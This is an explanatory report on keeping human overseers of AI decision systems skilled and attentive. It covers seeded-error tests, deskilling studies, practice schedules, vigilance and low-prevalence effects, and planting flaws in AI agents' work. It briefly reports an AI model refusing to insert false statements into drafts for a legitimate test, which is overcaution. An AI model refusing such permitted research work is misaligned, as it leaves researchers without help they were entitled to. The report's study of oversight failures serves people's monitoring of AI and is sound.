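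Real errors are too rare to fill a test, so Gan and Gan suggest seeded errors, which are planted in cases that someone has already verified. Writing good ones takes work. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, but AI models caught them too easily for the test to be useful. Making harder errors required deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. The housing office could similarly remove a document needed for a sound decision. But a seeded test measures only how well people find the kinds of errors that someone thought to plant.

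Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, also found that the AI model in their test refused to insert false statements into its own drafts, so they used separate software to add them. They are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, and have tried its scoring mainly on simulated candidates. The scoring penalizes false alarms, because counting only the errors caught would reward candidates for flagging too much. They also place true but surprising statements beside the errors, so that a candidate can't succeed by flagging whatever looks odd.

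A perfect score needs a small correction, because z(100%) is infinite. The usual method, which Peh and colleagues use, adds half a case to the number caught and one case to the total. Someone who catches 20 errors out of 20 then has a hit rate of 20.5 ÷ 21, or 97.6%.

The test also has to be long. With 100 errors and 100 clean cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25 for someone who catches half the errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. Their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 32% to 68%. That is precise enough to distinguish them from someone who meets the 90% target, but not to rank colleagues of similar ability. Using 400 clean cases cuts the standard error to 0.16. Adding clean cases helps more than adding errors, because false alarms are rare and a short test contains only a handful.

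A test in which half the cases contain errors also differs from the job, where errors are rarer. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people flag fewer cases and miss more targets when only about 2% of cases contain one. A good score on such a test shows that caseworkers can find errors when they expect them, but not that they keep looking for errors during routine work.

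### Estimating how fast skill fades

The 10% loss in the office's calculation was a guess, which repeated tests can replace with a measured rate. Suppose a team's skill measures 8, and then 4 after six periods with almost no practice. The team kept half its skill over six periods, which is about 89% per period, so the loss is about 11% per period.

A single retest of one person can't reliably show a loss of skill. In the simulation, skill at the organization with the middle checker would fall by about 0.37 in a period without practice or training, but a test with 100 errors and 100 clean cases has a standard error of about 0.8 on the same scale. The office therefore needs longer gaps between tests, more cases, or results from many people.

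It also needs records of the practice people actually did, because someone can attend a course or hold a job title without diagnosing cases. With those records, a statistical regression can separate the skill people retained from what practice and training added. Someone who did well on the first test by luck will seem to have lost more skill later. Gan and Gan's remedy is to score two halves of each test separately and use one half to correct for chance in the other.

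### Finding deference and silent failures

The office should give people some cases with the checker's output and comparable cases without it, and score the checker alone on the same cases. If people use the checker well and their errors are independent of the checker's, their squared d′ with the checker should equal their squared d′ without it plus the checker's squared d′.

For the person with 2.71 and the checker with 6.25, that sum is 8.96. A result close to 6.25 would mean that the person adds almost nothing to the checker. But part of a shortfall can arise because the checker reports only pass or fail and discards how close the case was. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated how much a person can gain from such an aid. By their formula, this pair could reach at most about 7.7, which would catch 87% of errors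 instead of 91%. The office should therefore look for other causes only when the result is clearly below 7.7.

In practice, people often fall well short of the ideal combination of their own judgment and an aid's. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, had volunteers judge whether images contained more blue or more orange dots. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer first. The volunteers did better with the aid than without it, but worse than if they had copied its answers, and about one unit of d′ below the ideal combination. Neither showing them how strong the aid's evidence was nor awarding points for correct answers made a difference. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports a similar experiment with 127 people, in which the shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. Both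 conditions are likely to apply to people who check advanced AI.

These volunteers trusted the aid too little, but an overseer who trusts a checker too much can end up with the same low total. To distinguish the two, the office has to look at the cases the checker got wrong. If caseworkers catch those errors when working alone but miss them after seeing the checker's approval, they are deferring to it. Shi and colleagues saw that pattern when they showed people the AI's suggestions. If caseworkers instead overrule the checker when it was right, they are ignoring useful evidence, and more warnings about overreliance would make things worse.

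Scoring the checker alone can also expose a silent failure. Suppose the city changes its definition of a household and the checker goes on applying the old one. It will still return a verdict on every case, but its d′ on new cases will fall. The office would miss the drop if it kept using last year's test cases, which follow the old definition. The reserve gives little protection until someone notices the failure, because caseworkers go on trusting the checker's verdicts. After that, the office is in an outage and the reserve calculation applies.

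### Accepting more false alarms during an outage

An organization that finds its reserve too small can ask people to flag more cases while the checker is down. In Gan and Gan's simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% at the start of an outage increases the share of errors caught from 21.5% to 50.6% at the organization with the best checker, and from 50.0% to 78.9% at the one with the middle checker. It also lowers the skill needed to catch 90% of errors from 8.31 to 4.26. But in a month with 80 household cases, the housing office would delay about 16 sound decisions instead of four.

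Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Under Peh and colleagues' rule, a caseworker should flag a decision when the odds that it is wrong exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If wrongly ending a family's benefit does 50 times as much harm as a needless delay, caseworkers should flag any decision with more than about a 2% chance of being wrong. More decisions exceed that threshold during an outage, because the checker is no longer removing errors first.

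An experiment by Sterchi and colleagues shows how this might work with real screeners. They told the screeners to pass a bag only if they could recognize every object in it as harmless. False alarms rose from 9% to 25%, while hits rose from 79% to 90% for familiar items and from 58% to 71% for new ones. If d′ had stayed constant, hits on new items would have risen to about 81%. The ordinary d′ formula overestimated the gain because some banned items are much harder to spot than others, so impressions of dangerous bags vary more than impressions of harmless ones.

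If the housing office's errors vary as much in difficulty, the middle organization's detection would rise from 50% to about 67%, not 79%. The office can check this by asking people how confident they are in each answer, which shows how hits and false alarms change together. It can then use a version of d′ that allows for the unequal spread.

The screeners also took about 11 seconds to clear a harmless bag, up from 7. Ten of the 31 barely changed how often they flagged bags, so the researchers left them out of these figures. An office that plans to lower its threshold in an outage should therefore rehearse the change and allow time for the slower work. If too many caseworkers don't adjust, it will have to delay the decisions or suspend them until the checker is back.

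## Keeping skills alive without the everyday work

The housing office has to plan its caseworkers' practice before it has enough repeated test results to know how fast they lose skill. Research on pilots, doctors and programmers gives some idea of which skills fade first and what kinds of practice help, though it doesn't show how fast people who check AI lose skill.

### Which skills fade first

Gan and Gan cite a 1998 meta-analysis in which Arthur and colleagues found that people lose unused cognitive skills, and skills that demand accuracy, faster than physical ones. Casner and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2014 when they tested airline pilots in a simulator. Pilots who relied on automation had kept their ability to control the aircraft by hand better than their ability to do the thinking that manual flight requires.

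An overseer's work is almost all thinking. A caseworker who hasn't decided a case for two years will still know how to open the file and fill in the form, but may no longer notice that two statements about a household can't both be true. The skills that colleagues can see may therefore last longest.

Long experience doesn't make up for a lack of recent practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent flying predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. The study was observational, so other differences between the pilots may explain part of the link. The finding is still a reason not to fill a skill reserve with senior people who have stopped doing the work.

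### Whether working with AI weakens unaided skill

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. Because of a separate trial, the AI was on some days and off others, so the same doctors still did many examinations without it.

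The study compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months or so before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the size of the drop.

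A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the doctors lost skill, because other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, early in the second period. The centers used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. The researchers didn't know the reason for referral for more than a third of the patients in the main comparison, so they couldn't fully adjust for changes in the mix of patients. They also had no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI during the same months. Detection rates fell most at the two centers where they had started highest, which could happen by chance if those centers had begun with a few unusually good months.

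Even with the AI on, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than when they had worked without it earlier. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less attentive.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. The doctors still did nearly half their examinations without AI, and they had 28 years of experience on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused and motivated without it, and more practice might do little to change that.

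*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a newer trial, found no lasting loss of skill. The trial followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it and after it was removed. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across.

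| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only statistically significant change was the less experienced doctors' improvement while they had the AI. Those in this group with the lowest rates at the start did far fewer examinations in the last phase. Once the analysis accounts for which doctors did the examinations, the group's apparent lasting gain, to a rate of 36.3%, almost disappears.

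Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegian doctors had lost it altogether and had to search unaided every time. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. But their trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

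Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after the AI was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, but people may improve over three years for reasons other than the AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish result as a signal that needs testing, not a demonstrated effect. That classification seems right, especially since the review doesn't include the Norwegian trial.

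None of these studies shows what happens to people who stop doing the work. A doctor using detection software still steers the camera, looks at the bowel wall and decides what to remove. An overseer who only approves finished decisions gets much less practice. The colonoscopy results are therefore mildly reassuring about AI that assists people, but they provide little evidence about AI that replaces them.

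The quality of the AI may also affect people's own standards. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) describes people who marked faces in videos for two to three weeks with a cautious AI that missed many faces. When they returned to marking by hand, novices had become much slower, while veterans were unaffected. One possible explanation in the paper is that users had come to accept the AI's incomplete work as good enough. Practice should therefore have a standard that doesn't come from the AI.

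### Learning the skill in the first place

New caseworkers may never acquire the skill that experienced ones could lose. Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026), in *From de-skilling to up-skilling*, call this "never-skilling" and consider it a greater long-term threat to medical education than deskilling.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI affects learning on the job. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

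The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average out of 27, a gap of about 15%, though Shen and Tamkin give it as 17%. The AI group also wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing faults in code). People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin believe is how they learned. This is worrying for oversight because finding faults is the skill an overseer needs most.

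How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal:

| What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

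These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so those who scored well may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The experiment lasted about an hour and tested people immediately afterwards. It shows that AI can get in the way of learning one new tool, but it doesn't show that someone trained with AI never becomes an expert.

People training with an AI may learn more if they make the decisions themselves. Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues (2024), in *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect*, trained 102 people for a quality-control task. Trainees were less motivated and learned less when the AI made the decisions during training. Those who made the decisions themselves, with the AI's advice, coped better after the AI failed.

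AI doesn't always hinder learning. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave people a lesson in professional writing, then had them practice either with an AI writing tool or alone. Those who used the tool put in less effort but improved more on a test they took without it the next day. One explanation is that the tool gave them good examples to learn from. A trainee overseer could benefit from good examples too, but would still need practice at finding faults in work that looks good.

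On-demand access to AI seems riskier. In a study that INSEAD Knowledge describes, students who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked learned less and practiced less. The researchers suggest alerts that flag an important decision without giving the answer. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites a similar result for high-school students, who did better while practicing with unrestricted AI but worse in exams once they lost it.

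AI can also change what beginners learn from their colleagues. In 12 of 13 accounts from interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), junior software developers no longer needed to ask senior colleagues how to implement something, because the AI told them. Their seniors therefore have fewer chances to notice what the juniors don't understand. Most of the juniors also said that learning through AI was shallower than learning by reading and trial and error.

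Becoming competent can take hundreds of cases. According to research cited by Pedersen and colleagues, a trainee needs 325 colonoscopies in male patients and 539 in female patients to reach adequate detection. Learning to handle benefit cases may take far fewer or far more. But if the housing office's ten caseworkers share five individual cases a day, each gets about 125 a year, and a newcomer would take more than two and a half years to reach 325.

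### Four ways to practice

**Reserved manual work.** The office can set aside some real cases for people to decide from start to finish without AI. This takes up the time the AI would have saved, and the person's decision may be worse than the AI's. The office can reduce that risk by running the AI in the background and comparing the two answers before the decision takes effect. The link between recent flying and manual skill supports this method, but the Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they did nearly half their examinations unaided. Reserved cases give people practice at making decisions, but little at finding an AI's errors if the AI is rarely wrong.

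People may also use the AI when they're not supposed to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of participants told to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot with stronger warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers then moved to a different recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. An office can more easily switch the AI off for reserved cases, though people could still use one on their phones.

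A simulator exercise with planted errors can show someone more errors in a day than they would see in years on the job, and they can find out immediately which ones they missed. Writing realistic cases takes the most work. Gan and Gan cite research finding that, in medical education, simulation combined with deliberate practice has taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. They warn that exercises may not reproduce the full range of cases people see in routine work.

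Simulated practice can also teach people to find the wrong errors. Research described by Knowledge at Wharton found that chess players who trained with computers were worse at spotting and exploiting human mistakes, because the computers didn't make the same kind. Conversely, if the office plants the mistakes caseworkers used to make, overseers may become good at finding those and still miss the AI's. Exercises should therefore use errors the AI has made, plus some unfamiliar ones.

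**Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer.** *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own. Overseers can instead write down a verdict and a reason before looking at the AI's decision. This adds little work because they have to review these cases anyway. It makes them think the case through and gives the office a record of what they would have decided without the AI.

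It is unknown whether writing down an answer before seeing the AI's preserves skill over the years, and Sánchez treats the practice's benefits in medicine as a hypothesis. People in a hurry might write a careless guess and then adopt the AI's answer. If the AI's answer is also their only feedback, they will learn its mistakes too. Someone therefore needs to establish the correct answer independently in at least a sample of cases, especially where the person and the AI disagree.

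An organization can **rotate** people between overseeing AI and doing the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation, mainly to keep people attentive, but don't test it. Rotating people means training more of them for each role and handing over unfinished work. It also requires manual work for them to rotate into.

Rotation can't make up for having too few cases. Suppose the housing office gives all five daily cases to two caseworkers for ten weeks, then to the next two, and so on. Each person still gets 125 cases a year, but goes 40 weeks without any. The office could give people more practice by keeping only five caseworkers, who would get 250 cases each, but it would have half as many people available when the checker failed.

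### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

Some regulators set a *practice floor*, the minimum amount of recent practice a person needs to stay qualified. Gan and Gan describe two American examples. A licensed nuclear reactor operator must do the job for at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts (56 or 60 hours) each calendar quarter to keep active status. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before returning to duty. Every licensed operator must also pass an annual operating test, and retraining includes practicing specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary.

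An airline pilot may not serve on a type of aircraft without having made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type within the preceding 90 days.

Hours on duty are easy to count, but an operator may have nothing to diagnose on a quiet shift. The annual test and the abnormal events help make up for this. The pilots' rule requires specific tasks, but three takeoffs and landings exercise only some of the thinking skills that Casner and colleagues found fading. A minimum practice requirement for overseers needs to count the cases they worked out themselves, not hours on duty or decisions approved.

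A regulator also has to know whether people practice. In 2013, after an increase in manual handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include manual flying in regular operations and training. According to a 2016 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, the agency had no process to ensure that pilots who had learned to manage automation could still fly well by hand, and no reliable way to tell how often they did so.

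An oversight body can avoid this problem more easily than an aviation regulator can, because its software can record which cases people decided with the AI switched off. The body should keep those records for each person, since an average can hide someone who never practices.

### A year of practice for one caseworker

The schedule below is an example for an experienced caseworker at the housing office, assuming a 2,000-hour working year and ten caseworkers in the office. The hours are invented, and none of these studies establishes how many are enough.

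| Practice | Amount | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whole cases with the AI off | 4 a month, 2 hours each | 96 |
| Writing a judgment before seeing the checker's verdict | 100 household cases, 15 extra minutes each | 25 |
| Finding seeded errors in a scored test | 50 cases a quarter, 30 minutes each | 100 |
| Going through missed errors with a colleague | 4 hours a quarter | 16 |
| Rehearsing an outage | Two 8-hour days | 16 |
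| **Total** | | **253** |

That is about one working hour in eight, or about one and a quarter full-time jobs across all ten caseworkers. The reactor operators' minimum is similar, at 224 to 240 hours a year, but they meet it by doing their ordinary job. The caseworkers' practice would mostly be extra, and *Managing the Human Fallback* explains why an employer may be reluctant to pay for it.

The office would choose the whole cases at random from every kind of benefit decision, including the income cases the AI normally handles. Otherwise people might pick easy ones, or lose the ability to judge cases that no longer reach them. Over a year, the quarterly tests would include 100 cases with errors and 100 without, enough for a rough measure of each person's skill. People would see their results only after finishing each batch, and the office would not reuse cases in later tests.

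The office could also set a minimum, such as eight of the 12 whole cases planned each quarter. Anyone who missed it, because of long leave or for another reason, would decide 12 cases alongside a qualified colleague before working alone again. Anyone who scored below the required level on the test would do the same, even if they had completed all their hours.

After a year or two, the office should adjust the schedule using its own results. If scores hold steady, it could randomly choose half the caseworkers, give them fewer whole cases, and see whether their scores fall below the others'. If scores drop, adding hours may not help, so the office should first check whether people are using AI during practice, whether they have become less careful, and whether the exercises resemble the errors they are missing.

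Newcomers need a different schedule, because 48 whole cases a year would be too few to learn from. If each case takes two hours, a newcomer could decide four a day and reach 325 in about 16 weeks. The office's AI handles only 12 benefit decisions a day, so most of the newcomers' cases would have to be old ones whose correct outcome the office has already established. Newcomers could ask an AI to explain the rules, but they would decide each case themselves. They would not see the checker's verdicts until they had passed the office's test without that help.

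## Holding attention when errors are rare

A caseworker who passes the housing office's test may still miss errors on an ordinary day, when the AI is nearly always right and the caseworker doesn't expect any. Psychologists have described three reasons for this. These reasons often occur together but call for different remedies, so an office needs to know which it is dealing with.

### Three reasons people miss rare errors

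In 1943, Britain's air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Mackworth had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report the rare double steps. They detected fewer of them after the first half hour. This decline in detection over time is called the *vigilance decrement*. One study cited in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* measured a 15% drop over 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

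Psychologists still disagree about why people miss more signals over time, as Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) note in *Advances in vigilance research*. People may become worse at telling signals from non-signals (a lower d′), or they may become less willing to report a doubtful signal. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the research, describes a 1995 analysis in which sensitivity fell in most of 138 experimental conditions. Critics replied that people in these experiments make almost no false alarms. If people become more cautious, their hits fall but their false alarms have almost no room to fall, so the calculated d′ drops even if their sensitivity hasn't changed. A newer analysis of a large data set suggests that people stop paying attention for moments at a time.

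The vigilance decrement may matter less for overseers whose material stays in front of them. Mackworth's signals were brief, and the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view. Someone watching an AI agent work live is in much the same position as Mackworth's volunteers, but a caseworker reading a file can look again, so other causes may better explain what the caseworker misses.

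*Automation complacency* means checking a machine too little because it usually works. It comes from trust in the machine rather than from time spent watching it. Both experts and novices show it, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. In one experiment, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand.

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias both involve a lack of attention. Both tend to increase when people are busy, according to *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*. A person with several tasks may look away from the one that seems to run well without them, which can be a sensible use of time if the machine's errors are rare enough.

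The third cause is the *low-prevalence effect*, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to it in 2005. Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, had students look for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. The students knew how common the tools were and learned after each answer whether they were right. They missed 6.3% of the tools when half the images contained one, 19.0% when a tenth did, and 33.4% when one in 50 did.

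Their d′ barely changed, falling from 3.63 to 3.45. They had mostly become less willing to say that a tool was there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews eye-tracking studies showing that people looking for rare targets examine fewer objects and are less likely to recognize a target when they look straight at it. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the low-prevalence effect too.

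### Telling the causes apart

A reliable AI can produce all three problems at once, because it makes errors rare, earns people's trust and gives them long stretches with nothing to correct. Anthropic's testers, who refused fewer dangerous commands after many harmless prompts, could have been affected by any of them. An office can separate the causes by planting errors and changing one condition at a time:

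| Comparison | Likely cause if people miss more in the first condition |
|---|---|
| The end of a session and its beginning, with errors equally common | Vigilance decrement |
| Work from a long-trusted AI and work from a new one, with errors equally common | Automation complacency |
| Sessions with few errors and sessions with many, equally long | Low-prevalence effect |

Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies suggesting that people at first expect too many signals and report fewer as they learn how rare the signals are. Part of what looks like fatigue in the first comparison may therefore be a low-prevalence effect that takes time to develop. Giving people practice at the true error rate before the session would make the two easier to tell apart.

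### Why trying harder is not enough

Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive did not reduce the decline in their performance, but a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on how they were doing reduced or removed it. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. An office whose overseers watch live systems should therefore schedule breaks and switch people between tasks, whatever it does about motivation.

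Breaks don't make errors more common. The low-prevalence effect also persists when people have a reason to try. For one session, Miyazaki put two cameras in the room and told the students that someone would analyze their behavior. They missed 30.7% of the rarest tools when filmed and 33.4% when not. Filming reduced misses slightly at every level of rarity, but filmed students still missed rare tools about five times as often as common ones.

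Researchers have tried many other remedies. Most of the results below come from a review of earlier work in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Making people wait before they answer | The effect remained |
| Showing people which parts of an image they haven't looked at | They searched no more thoroughly, and the effect remained |
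| Showing half the items at a time | The effect remained |
| Letting people correct an answer they have just given | It removed the effect in one study but did little in harder searches |
| Asking which item looks most like a target | It removed the effect, but people pick an item in every image. When they then had to decide whether that item was a target, the effect returned |
| Having a second person search too | It helped in one study but not in another |

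Adding people can even lead to more misses if the majority decides. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and the majority vote of seven students missed more. Voting reinforces the more common answer, which for a rare target can be that nothing is there.

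Asking people for probabilities can help a group catch cases that a majority vote would miss. In a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labeling app, 20% of the cells were cancerous. Yes-or-no majority votes of nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Other users estimated how likely each cell was to be cancerous. Their estimates were too low, so Epping and colleagues corrected them using images with known answers. The corrected averages of nine people's estimates missed about 9% of the cancerous cells, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

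The housing office could similarly ask caseworkers how likely each decision is to be wrong, as well as whether to approve it. This would reveal doubts that caseworkers have but don't act on, though it wouldn't help if nobody had read the file properly.

### Making errors seem more common

If people miss errors because errors are rare, an office can add some. Becker and colleagues tested this in four experiments with students at Michigan State University.

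In the first, 102 students searched for a T among 12 letters, the rest of them slightly misshapen Ls. In one block, each student did 250 searches without feedback, 10% of which contained a T. In another, they did 250 similar searches plus 50 extra ones that were followed by feedback. About half the students got the extra searches together in the middle of the block, with a T in half of those searches. The other students got them scattered through the block, with a T in every one.

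Both arrangements improved detection in the ordinary searches, with no statistically significant difference between them. False alarms stayed below about 2%. Students also took longer to decide that no T was there, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8. The scattered version had raised the share of searches containing a T from 10% to 25%.

The second experiment tested whether the benefit extends to targets that don't resemble the planted ones. This time, 160 students looked for either a T among Ls or an O among Qs, and the researchers varied how often each letter appeared in the planted searches. Detection improved most for a letter that appeared in every planted search and did not improve for a letter that appeared in none.

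Eye tracking in the third experiment, with 32 students, helps explain why. Planted searches raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%, but the students did not examine significantly more letters before giving up. Instead, they looked first at letters that resembled the target the researchers had planted most often.

The fourth experiment, with 81 students, removed the feedback for about half of them. Students without feedback still improved at detecting the frequently planted letter, but only those with feedback improved on the rarely planted one. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly by making people think targets are more common. They still recommend feedback, partly because a missed target can't change someone's expectations unless they find out they missed it.

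The experiments used short sessions and simple shapes, and even the "rare" targets appeared in one of every ten searches. An overseer checking benefit decisions has to reason about what a document means, and the errors may share no visible feature. The results suggest that planting errors is promising, but they don't show how much it would help an overseer over months of work.

The labeling experiment offers some evidence from paid work. Users got feedback on a third of the images, for which the answers were known. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among those images from 20% to 50%, users missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images, where the share stayed at 20%, but raised more false alarms.

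### What airports have learned

Many airports already plant targets using a system called *threat image projection*, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, the system reveals that the threat was fake. It also records the share of projected threats that each screener finds. EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test if their share falls below a minimum (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

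The score measures how well people find projected threats, which may be easier to find than real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic, because the threat was oddly placed or no attacker would leave it there. That included 65% of the images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of the images of bags. Screeners at the airport found 88% of projected threats on average, which probably overstates how many real ones they would find.

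The score is more useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on it also tend to do well on a separate certification test. But it doesn't count false alarms, so an office that copies the method should also report d′.

Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that hadn't, and screeners said it made the job more engaging. Outsiders can't easily check how well it works in the United States, where the performance data are restricted.

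AI companies have tested their automated checkers with planted failures, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who back them up, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). The report, from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, proposes planting flaws throughout the work of a company's AI agents. The company would report the share that gets past both the automated checkers and the people. An office should also record which checks each planted error got past, because the person is never tested on errors the checker stops.

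### When people notice the problem but believe the AI

Planted errors encourage people to look, but someone who has looked may still accept the AI's answer. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied this with 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

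They then lowered the accuracy of the AI's advice from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten. In the last set, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong. The physicians' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first set to 58.3% in the last. Half the recordings were abnormal, so guessing would have given 50%.

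Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

Half the physicians had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. In the last set, they were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's advice first. Schlicker and colleagues had expected answering first to reduce overreliance, as it had in earlier research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026).

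The accuracy of these physicians' first judgments did not fall significantly from set to set, so they lost accuracy by changing correct answers after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their first judgments fell anyway, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led the physicians to doubt themselves when they and the AI disagreed. Judging first had made them examine the case, but it gave them no way to know which answer to believe.

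The study has limits. The AI declined faster than most real systems would, and the mismatched pictures make the last set hard to interpret. The physicians also had no patient to examine and no other clinical information. Still, errors were common by the end, so rarity can't explain why so few people noticed.

An office can still learn from first judgments if it doesn't rely on each person to interpret them. Suppose someone working alone is right in 70% of yes-or-no cases, and their errors are independent of the AI's. If the AI is right 90% of the time, they will disagree with it in 34% of cases. If the AI is always wrong, they will disagree in 70%. Software can detect that disagreements have roughly doubled, even if each person assumes the mistake is their own. It could then alert someone to check the AI against cases with known answers. This method can detect a large decline in the AI's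 accuracy, but not one error in 1,000.

### Planting errors in 200 reviews a day

Suppose ten caseworkers in a larger city's housing office review 200 cases a day between them. If the AI makes a serious error in one decision in 1,000, a real error reaches the office about every five working days, and each caseworker sees one about every ten weeks. If 5% of the reviews are seeded errors, the office also sees ten of those a day, an average of one per caseworker.

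A month of 20 working days would include 200 seeded errors, enough to measure the office's detection rate to within about seven percentage points, whereas 200 real errors would take four years to accumulate.

The gain in real errors caught may be small. The office would run 2,500 seeded reviews a year, and about 50 real errors would arrive in that time. If detection rose by eight points, roughly as in Becker and colleagues' third experiment, caseworkers would catch four more real errors a year. Each additional catch would require more than 600 seeded reviews. That could be worthwhile if an error can make a family lose its home, but not if it only delays a receipt.

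The smaller office described earlier, with five individual cases a day, would see only one seeded error every four days at the same rate. It would need to seed errors in a larger share of cases or rely more on its quarterly tests.

Caseworkers may learn to recognize the seeded cases. If there were exactly ten every day, they could relax after the tenth, so each review should have an independent 5% chance of being seeded. The daily number would then usually vary between about four and 16. Seeded files should also have ordinary dates, names and formatting, and each should appear only once, like the test cases.

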